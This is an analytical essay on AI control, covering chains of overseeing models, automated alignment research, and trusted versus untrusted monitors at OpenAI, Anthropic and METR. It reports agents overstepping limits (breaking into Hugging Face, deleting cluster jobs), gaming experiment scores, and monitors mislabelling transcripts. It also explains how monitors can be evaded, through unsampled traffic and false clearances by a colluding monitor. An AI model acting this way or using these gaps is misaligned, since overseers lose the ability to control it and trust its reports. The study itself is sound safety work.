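The researchers then related these game scores to general capability, measured by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected three phases. Below some minimum capability, a model can't play the game and its score stays flat. Above that, the score rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then it is flat again. Scores on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern.

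They tried four oversight games. The last column of the table gives their estimate for a whole chain with the best-performing number of steps. The chain starts with a Guard 400 general Elo points below the model it must ultimately oversee.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Chain success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group discussion | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
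| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has planted in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

These figures are low, and they fall further for larger gaps. The highest, 51.7% in Debate, is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. For stronger systems, the Debate estimate levels off at about 50%.

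Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes. Stronger Houdinis did better in it because they more often planted a fault that worked. More encouragingly, Guards caught working faults about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them.

To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues divided the general capability gap into equal parts. The first Guard oversees a model one part above it, that model becomes the next Guard, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the Guards' chances of winning and compared chains of 1 to 20 steps.

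The answer depends on who would win between a Guard and a Houdini of equal general capability. If the Guard would, then smaller steps bring each contest closer to one that the Guard usually wins, and a larger total gap calls for more steps. In the extreme case where the game is very hard for the Houdini, and both sides gain one game point per general point, the best number approaches

number of steps = gap × ln(10)/400,

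which is one step for every 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points would then call for about nine. If the Houdini would win between equals, a single step is best, since each additional link is one more contest the Guard will probably lose.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from capability than Houdinis do, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. For larger gaps, one step is best again because the Houdini's faster improvement gives it the advantage.

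The figures at 400 points are extrapolations, because the models in the study span only 274 points on the Chatbot Arena scale, from 1,103 to 1,377. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that neither side's skill levels off. The researchers also prompted ordinary models to play the hostile part, and the models date from early 2025 or before. I therefore trust the slopes more than the percentages.

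### How many steps to take

An invented example shows why adding links helps at first and then hurts. Suppose that overseeing a model d Elo points stronger succeeds with probability

p(d) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − 400)/400)),

and that every step has to succeed. This is the formula of Engels and colleagues for the case in which both sides gain equally from capability and the first Guard's game score equals the final Houdini's. The table crosses a gap of 400 points in equal steps.

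| Steps | Size of each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 133 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Smaller steps are safer, but even a step of size zero, in which a model oversees its equal, succeeds only 91% of the time under this formula. Each link therefore has at least a 9% chance of failure. Going from one step to two makes each contest so much easier that the overall chance of success rises despite the extra link. After that, each step is already fairly easy, and adding more links introduces more risk than the smaller steps remove.

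A chain helps more when the gap is larger, though it also succeeds less often. Across a gap of 800 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and the best chain, which has four steps, succeeds 33% of the time. Even a step of size zero fails 9% of the time, and lowering that rate would help far more than changing the number of steps. If it were 1% and the formula otherwise kept its shape, the best chain across 400 points would succeed 94% of the time.

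Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If two steps each fail 24% of the time, the chain's chance of success ranges from 52%, if the failures never coincide, to 76%, if they always do. In this example, two steps are therefore more likely to succeed than one under any pattern of dependence, though possibly not by much. With four steps, the range is 40% to 85%, so the chain could be much more likely to succeed than a single step, or somewhat less likely.

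For given success rates at each link, a chain is more likely to succeed if its failures overlap, because one failure is enough to break it and further failures do no more harm. Shared blind spots are still dangerous because the developer has to estimate those success rates, and using the same flawed test at every link makes every estimate wrong. If links fail independently, a chain of ten succeeds about 90% of the time when each link is 99% reliable, but only about 35% of the time when each is really 90% reliable.

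The example also assumes that each step either fully succeeds or fully fails. A model might pass with a minor flaw that makes it a slightly worse judge of the next model, which would make later steps less reliable than their size suggests. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them, but their single-step games can't show which.

If developers repeat the whole process, with an independent probability p of permanently losing control each time, their chance of still being in control falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) repetitions. That is about 7 repetitions if p is 10% and 69 if p is 1%.

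### What the trust in each link rests on

The developer trusts the first model in the chain because tests show that it can't scheme. The second model is above the trust ceiling, where that argument no longer holds, so the developer trusts it because the first model approved it. The developer then trusts the third because the second approved it. After the first step, inability to scheme supports the chain only indirectly, and trust in each new model depends on the honesty and judgement of the model before it.

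The central objection to nested oversight is that no reliable test shows that a capable model isn't scheming, and narrowing the capability gap between successive models doesn't change that. An overseer as capable as the model it examines might understand all of the model's work and still be unable to tell why the model behaves well.

The games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also leave out how a developer produces a trustworthy model. A Guard wins by catching or stopping a hostile model, and the calculation then uses a model of that strength as the next Guard. But catching a hostile model doesn't make it trustworthy. If the developer simply retrains the rejected model until the overseer approves it, the model may learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming trustworthy.

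Even honest overseers could approve the wrong model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a chain in which copies of one model work with human researchers to produce the evidence on whether its successor is scheming. The hope is that if the capability gap stays small, the current model can still align its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even without sabotage.

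The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining evidence. Suppose a model writes ten papers, each indicating that its successor is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong even though none has an error of its own.

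Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in a model's research than in a person's. Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. The researchers imagine a model that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from the filename. Copies of one model share their weights and training, so their errors are probably more alike than those of separate human researchers.

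In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes, but here the developer might learn of a mistake only after deploying a misaligned model and making it the next overseer. For that reason, when the successor will itself be an overseer, Bowkis and colleagues require the assessment to also estimate whether people will be able to assess the successor's research well enough to judge the model that follows it.

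The harm done by one untrustworthy model in the chain depends on how it affects the models after it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the successor a trustworthy overseer approves is trustworthy 95% of the time. If an untrustworthy overseer deliberately chooses successors that share its aims, we can assume it never approves a trustworthy one, and the chance that the tenth successor is trustworthy is about 60%. If the overseer is merely incompetent, half of its successors might still be trustworthy, and the chance levels off at about 91%. Scheming is therefore much more damaging in an overseer than in a model that does only ordinary work.

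Recent evidence suggests that verdicts on capable models can be wrong. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution, but says that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult. A developer can add tests after an incident, but an overseer in a chain has to detect the problem before its successor takes over.

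### What a predecessor can do besides judge

Supporters of a chain can reply that a predecessor can do more than give a verdict on its successor. It can look for the successor's faults, write training data to correct them, and build tests that people can run themselves. The developer would then have evidence beyond one model's opinion of another.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case of this approach, where AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors. It requires that those systems not be scheming, and that they be aligned and competent enough at the tasks that matter. It also recommends handing over to models that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research. Doing so keeps the first unsupported step small but doesn't establish that the model taking it is honest.

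Evidence from practice is scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols, which include such chains, in production. However, some experiments have tested single steps. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning a model with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents that research how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers at this task.

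In the most relevant study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

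The researchers made these scores difficult to inflate. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, never saw the test questions, and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the target's general abilities, and they kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents throughout.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Improvements did not carry over when agents had optimised for only one benchmark. The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, but those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of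 about 150 attempts.

In these experiments a strong model corrected much weaker ones, whereas a chain needs weaker models to correct stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tested that direction in one further experiment, in which they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The step was small, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general capability.

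Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not propose new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The researchers rejected any solution that made a fault significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

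This supports the reply, because a weaker model did most of a job that would otherwise have needed much more data and human effort. The small training set also helps with trust, because people could read all 2,400 examples. They might miss a subtle influence, but they would not have to rely on the weaker model's report of what it had taught its successor. They could also repeat the audit themselves.

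The 65% figure needs some caution, however, because Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. In the main experiments, the researchers used the audit, which simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, only as a final check and did not select any method by its score. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already had some training on alignment-relevant data. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards.

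The agents mostly behaved well. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers reported no methods from those attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so the study doesn't show that a weaker monitor would have caught as much.

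The larger limitation for a chain of trusted models is that the experiment covered only ten faults that people had already identified and could score. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of research the easiest to supervise, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research without such measures. Deciding whether a capable model is scheming is research without such measures. A scheming model could do well on all ten, so a predecessor that trained it to do better on them would not have shown that it was honest.

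The experiment also didn't form a chain, because the corrected version of Opus 4.8 did not then align a stronger model. Nobody knows what faults it would have passed on. The researchers don't claim that Sonnet 5 is too weak to scheme, and a chain has no secure starting point unless its first model is trusted on independent grounds.

Chen and colleagues suggest a way to look for faults that nobody has yet measured. A developer could train a model to forecast a new generation's failures from its training, its capabilities and the failures of earlier generations. Past releases would provide known answers, since researchers could have the model predict faults that were discovered only later. A predecessor could use these forecasts to decide where to look, but they would be weakest for kinds of failure that no earlier generation had shown.

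## The case for using strong monitors that are not trusted

A chain of trusted models needs a reliable way to judge each new model's honesty, which nobody has. Untrusted monitoring does not need one. The developer uses one of its strongest models as the monitor, assumes it might be scheming, and tests how it behaves in that one job. Each new frontier model can take over as monitor soon after its release, so the capability gap stays small.

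### Why developers may never draw the line

J. Bostock, a researcher who has worked on untrusted monitoring, argued in March 2026 that developers will probably adopt it by default. Bostock had long assumed that companies would use trusted monitors, and that untrusted monitoring was an exotic option requiring a lot of extra work.

The argument starts from the difficulty of establishing that a model can be trusted. Good evidence that a model has no hidden long-term aims is hard to find, and it mostly consists of showing that the model couldn't scheme very well. Collecting it requires a careful evaluation of each model, but companies now release models in version increments of 0.1 and have cut back their capability tests accordingly. Claude had already become too capable for several tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities, so Anthropic assessed its skill at AI research by interviewing employees.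 Bostock expects tests of trustworthiness to run into the same problems and give unclear results.

Companies also have little reason to announce that they can't trust a model, since this would look bad to the public and to their own staff. Employees may also disagree about whether a model can be trusted. Bostock therefore expects a gradual shift from models that people generally trust to models that they generally don't, with no agreed point at which the change happens. Staff would doubt their newest model without agreeing on which older ones were safe to rely on.

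Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 partly fits this forecast. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of a cybersecurity incident, though it acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A company will evidently publish an unflattering judgement about its models. But the rating grades overall risk and doesn't sort individual models into trusted and untrusted.

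Bostock argues that the usual case for weaker monitors, that they are cheaper and faster, may be false. Claude Opus 4.5 was cheaper and faster than Opus 4, and a newer reasoning model can cost less to run than its predecessor because it uses fewer tokens per answer. Bostock adds that running models internally costs little compared with salaries, training and experiments.

That last point looks weaker now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as it monitors. The comparison of old and new models also leaves out small new models, which can run on little computation. Developers often train these to imitate larger models, so they may inherit the larger models' flaws. Inherited aims matter less if the small model is too weak to scheme, but it would still be a worse monitor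 if it inherited blind spots.

### Trust limited to one task

Bostock also argues that untrusted monitoring is a form of trusted monitoring with a narrower scope. On this view, trusting a model in some setting means having tested it thoroughly enough to predict the important parts of its behaviour there. A trusted model in the usual sense meets this standard in every setting, but a monitor needs to meet it only when monitoring.

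The developer would test the untrusted monitor with honeypots (here, transcripts planted to see whether the monitor reports what it should) and remove details that distinguish tests from real use. Bostock thinks this takes less human effort than showing that a model is trustworthy in general, and that human effort is probably the scarcest resource.

The narrower scope makes the job easier. A monitor can work without tools or access to other systems, so the main way it can do harm is by giving a wrong score. The developer can also make the tests from real transcripts. If a monitor correctly reports all of n test cases, then by a standard statistical rule, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 cases without a failure would suggest a rate below 1%.

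This bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the cases the monitor will face and the monitor treats them as it would treat real ones. Testing on one task means the developer has fewer situations to sample, but the most important one, a capable agent seriously working against the company, may never have occurred. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Limited trust therefore depends, like general trust, on inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. The inability argument was attractive because it avoided that inference.

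### How OpenAI monitors its agents

By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was about its best model at the time. The monitor saw everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's chain of thought, and people received the more serious cases for review within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups. A member of the monitoring team said several monitors, including older models, checked each record.

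OpenAI reported that this system flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as other cases they had not. One commenter called that a weak test, because employees report only what they happen to notice. The team member answered that an agent would first have to think of a way past the monitor, and that its chain of thought would probably reveal the plan. OpenAI was also making adversarial tests of the monitor a high priority.

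OpenAI changed its monitoring twice over the summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published in July, describes a model that worked alone for very long periods and took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows all of the model's work, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

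In August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI described a multi-stage monitoring system. Classifiers read the agent's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computation. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

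The new system is mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it is mandatory whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every run with tools.

Outside reviewers also found gaps in the earlier system. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported in October that they estimated OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the work its internal agents did on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. This doesn't directly contradict the 99.9% figure, which covered coding traffic in March.

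The reviewers also found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their estimate doesn't apply to the version OpenAI described in August.

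### How Anthropic monitors its agents

Anthropic uses strong models as monitors, but not its strongest ones. ai.rud.is lists the monitors and sampling rates from the August risk report. Some monitors read only the agent's output, while others also read the prompt. The last column gives the chance that a monitor reads at least one of ten harmful cases, assuming the system samples each case independently.

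| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share sampled | Chance of reading at least one of ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, common agent setups | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | All | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% | 40% |
| Consequential tool calls, common coding setups | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
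| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week, which AI control researchers read themselves.

Even a strong monitor can catch harm only in the traffic it reads. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a monitor that flagged every harmful case it read would still miss 99.8% of all harmful cases. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating were in the traffic that was not sampled. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out by noticing the deletion. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

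Anthropic has since extended the system. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that monitoring after the fact now covers most other internal work by frontier agents. The company also built a classifier that watches evaluations in real time for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

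According to the same post, automated monitors had flagged some training environments as open to cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic also had an internal model stronger than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitors therefore trail its best agents, but they are probably too capable to be trusted on the grounds of inability. Opus 4.8 can run alignment experiments for two days, and a developer would struggle to show that such a model couldn't plan a deception. Using such models as monitors leaves some of the capability gap in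 place without providing the assurance that a trusted model would.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

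METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the achievable robustness to increase substantially within months. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Apart from one exercise at Anthropic, METR's published summaries don't separate Google's or Meta's monitoring from that of the other companies, and METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

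In the exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that with this access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Since the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, METR thought it would be very hard for models at the time to get past the monitors. METR reached this conclusion before Astra, whose chain of thought is less informative.

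The assessment is limited because the companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact private details. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

The main objection to untrusted monitoring is that a monitor as capable as the agent may share its aims, particularly if both are copies of the same model. The developer would then be relying on one possible schemer to report another. When a commenter raised this with OpenAI's monitoring team, a team member agreed that it was a concern. The team still preferred to use its most powerful models as monitors, largely because the misbehaviour it had seen came from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing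 to complete it.

The case for a strong monitor depends heavily on the kind of misbehaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong monitor catches 90% of harmful actions when it reports honestly, and a weak trusted monitor catches 40%. If there is a 10% chance that the strong monitor withholds what it finds, it still catches 81% on average, about twice as many as the weak one.

That average is misleading if the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model. If the agent is only overeager, that gives no reason to think the monitor is dishonest, so the strong monitor catches about 90%. If the agent is scheming, the monitor probably is too. If the strong monitor then has a 90% chance of withholding what it finds, it catches only 9%. The trusted monitor does better whenever that chance is above 56%, if it still catches 40% of what a scheming agent does, which may be optimistic.

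Most of the misbehaviour observed so far supports using strong monitors. METR's assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. OpenAI also detected no scheming in March, but this is weaker evidence because its main monitor was GPT-5.4, and a scheming monitor would also have reported nothing.

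However, monitors have given false reports in simulations. Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models, acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Anthropic's summary says the case studies involved models from several developers. The case studies show that capable models can misreport what they read, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the simulations were built to study misbehaviour.

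A monitor can also fail unintentionally because it shares the agent's errors of judgement. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic's models had been told that their test environments were simulated, and the company thinks they may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection to fit this belief. A monitor with the same tendency could read the same evidence and find nothing wrong.

More testing helps with these problems only as far as the tests resemble real use. OpenAI writes that tests will never match real use perfectly, and its long-running model failed in ways its existing tests had missed. OpenAI was describing agents, but the point applies equally to a strong model that monitors them.

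### A smaller job for the trusted model

A developer can answer part of this objection by keeping a weaker trusted model to check the strong monitor. OpenAI does something close to this by using older models alongside its main monitor, although it doesn't claim that the older models are trusted in the sense used in AI control.

The skill a trusted model needs to check a strong monitor depends on the monitor's verdict. When the monitor flags a transcript, it can point to the suspicious step, and the trusted model only has to confirm that the step is there and falls outside the assigned task. When the monitor clears a transcript, the trusted model has to confirm that nothing in it is harmful, which can take as much skill as the original monitoring. These harder checks matter because a dishonest monitor would do its damage by clearing harmful work.

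The trusted model doesn't have to catch every false clearance, though. If it detects each one independently with probability q, its chance of detecting at least one of k is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a checker has only a 10% chance of catching each false clearance, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one in ten and a 90% chance of catching at least one in 22. A checker that would be a poor monitor could therefore still expose a strong monitor that repeatedly withheld what it found. It would be little help against a single disastrous action. Repetition would also help less if the false clearances were alike, since a weak model that can't understand one of them probably can't understand the others.

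One false clearance wouldn't prove that the strong monitor is dishonest, because honest monitors make mistakes too. The developer would have to compare its error rates in tests and in use. Suppose it misses 5% of easy cases in tests, but in use it has missed 30% of the cases that the trusted model found and people confirmed. The developer would need to investigate that difference, whether the cause was dishonesty or tests that were too easy.

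A trusted model could also help choose what the strong monitor reads. A strong monitor that catches 90% of the harmful cases it sees, but sees only 0.2% of the traffic, catches 0.18% overall. If a cheap model read everything and passed on a fifth of the harmful cases, the same strong monitor would catch 18%, provided the developer could afford to have it read everything passed on. Anthropic used a similar division when it searched for further incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access cut about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. OpenAI, however, does this filtering with classifiers that read the agent's internal activity, so the filter need not be a language model.

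These smaller jobs weaken Bostock's argument about the burden of establishing trust, which assumes that a developer must prove that every model it wants to use is trustworthy. A developer that needs only a checker can establish trust in one weak model, for which the inability argument is easiest to make, and keep using that model unchanged. But the developer would still have to agree that at least one model is trustworthy, and Bostock expects companies to avoid making that judgement.

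The trusted tier therefore remains useful under untrusted monitoring. It needs less skill than a tier that does all the monitoring, but it still needs some. On the hard test set where GPT-5-nano caught no attacks, a checker like it would have a q of zero and would never expose a false clearance, however many the strong monitor gave.

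## Whether a strengthened monitor can still be trusted

Fine-tuning, longer reasoning and scaffolding can improve a weak monitor, but each changes the monitor from the version the developer tested when deciding to trust it.

Detecting deception may also require much of the same understanding as scheming. To see why an agent would delete a log, a monitor has to understand that the log is evidence, that someone may read it, and that the agent may not want this. A model that can work this out about another agent may soon be able to apply the same reasoning to its own actions. If the two skills always improve together, training a better monitor will eventually push it past the trust ceiling, leaving the developer with another untrusted model.

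### How the two skills could come apart

Scheming takes several abilities at once, and a model that lacks one of them can't scheme, however good it is at the rest. As a rough simplification, the weakest ability sets the limit:

scheming ability = min(understanding of deception, knowledge of its own situation, skill at acting unnoticed)

A monitor mainly needs to understand deception. It can score a transcript without knowing who runs it, how often people check its scores or what happens after a flag. If training improves only its understanding of deception, and another ability that scheming requires stays low, the monitor gets better without coming any closer to scheming.

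Being unskilled at acting unnoticed limits a dishonest monitor less than it limits a dishonest agent. An agent that wants to do harm has to carry out a series of actions that all look ordinary, while a monitor only has to give a harmful transcript a low score, which looks like an honest mistake. The monitor would still need to know which transcripts to clear and when nobody is testing it. The argument that a monitor is unable to do harm therefore depends mostly on it knowing little about its own situation, and a developer should track that knowledge more closely than the monitor's other abilities.

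The evidence is indirect on whether a model can get better at monitoring without also getting better at avoiding detection. METR found that models good at one tend to be good at the other, but those models differ in general capability, which raises many skills together. Training aimed at monitoring might improve only monitoring.

METR's risk assessment of early 2026 is more encouraging. Agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. Evidently, a model can get much better at one kind of work without a matching improvement in stealth. But a monitor also has to model an adversary, so the weakness that keeps a model trusted may be one reason it monitors poorly.

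The oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran suggest that whether models can get better at oversight without getting better at deception depends on the task. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at deceiving the judge, whereas in Mafia both skills rose with capability. A direct way to test this in monitors would be to fine-tune a weak model to monitor, then compare its stealth and situational awareness before and after. The studies of trained monitors mainly report how much the monitors detect, so they don't show whether the training also changes those abilities.

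### Current tests of inability

The experiment could use the stealth and situational awareness tests that Phuong and colleagues designed, which Google DeepMind runs on its new models. In one test, "Max Tokens", the agent's task requires a longer answer than its settings allow, so it can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration. In another, "Strategic Rule Breaking", the agent handles customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system checks some of its work. To get the highest score, the agent must work out how the checks operate and when breaking a rule is to its advantage.

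According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The company gave a slightly earlier version of the model 50 attempts at each test, with scaffolding that let it reason in writing and reflect on its plans. The model did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models overall but much worse on one of the stealth tests.

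Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a large improvement in situational awareness. The model succeeded almost every time on three tests, including Max Tokens, that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other situational awareness tests were uneven, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. It stayed below the level at which the company raises an alert.

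Situational awareness therefore rose while stealth stayed about the same, so these two components of scheming can change independently. For a developer choosing monitors, this is worse than the reverse, because a monitor's inability to scheme depends mainly on poor situational awareness. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Some of the improvement may have come from that extra reasoning, which is one of the ways to strengthen a weak monitor.

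Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) turned these abilities into a "tracked capability level". A model reaches this level when the company can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may accept that risk if it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to cause such harm. Above this level, the company may therefore rely on evidence about alignment, which Shlegeris thought too weak a basis for trusting capable models.

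Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument of Phuong and colleagues. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praises the argument's clear structure and published tests but disputes its premise that severe harm takes the stealth of a top human. Software changes have caused severe harm even when nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a mistaken software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A monitor that can't scheme could still let changes like these through by mistake, so proving that it can't scheme doesn't show that it is good enough for the job.

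Barrett and colleagues also point out that the developer is working to add capabilities that would undermine its own argument, since situational awareness makes a product more useful. They want the developer to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A developer who trains a trusted model to think about deception has even more reason to write this down beforehand.

These tests may also be too hard to show changes in a weak model, because they were built to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous. A small monitor might fail all fifteen tests both before and after its training, even if it had become noticeably more aware of its situation. A developer would need partial scores or easier versions of the tests to see such a change.

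### What fine-tuning can add or pass on

A developer may need to repeat the inability tests after fine-tuning, depending on what the training did. Shlegeris's quiz already includes some fine-tuning, so the result estimates the best the model can do with what it knows. Further training that only brings out existing ability shouldn't take the model past that estimate, but training that adds ability could. Since a developer can't be sure beforehand which kind it is doing, and the quiz takes few resources compared with the training, it makes sense to repeat the quiz for every new version of the monitor.

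Google DeepMind has a narrower rule for its own models. It repeats the full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, it considers the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and it may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. That is reasonable for an ordinary product update, but general benchmarks shouldn't decide whether a developer retests a monitor trained to recognise scheming, because the monitor might understand deception much better than before and still get the same scores.

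A capability test also can't show whether a monitor has acquired anything besides capability from its teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model's traits passed to a student through apparently unrelated data. This happened when the teacher and student started from the same base model weights.

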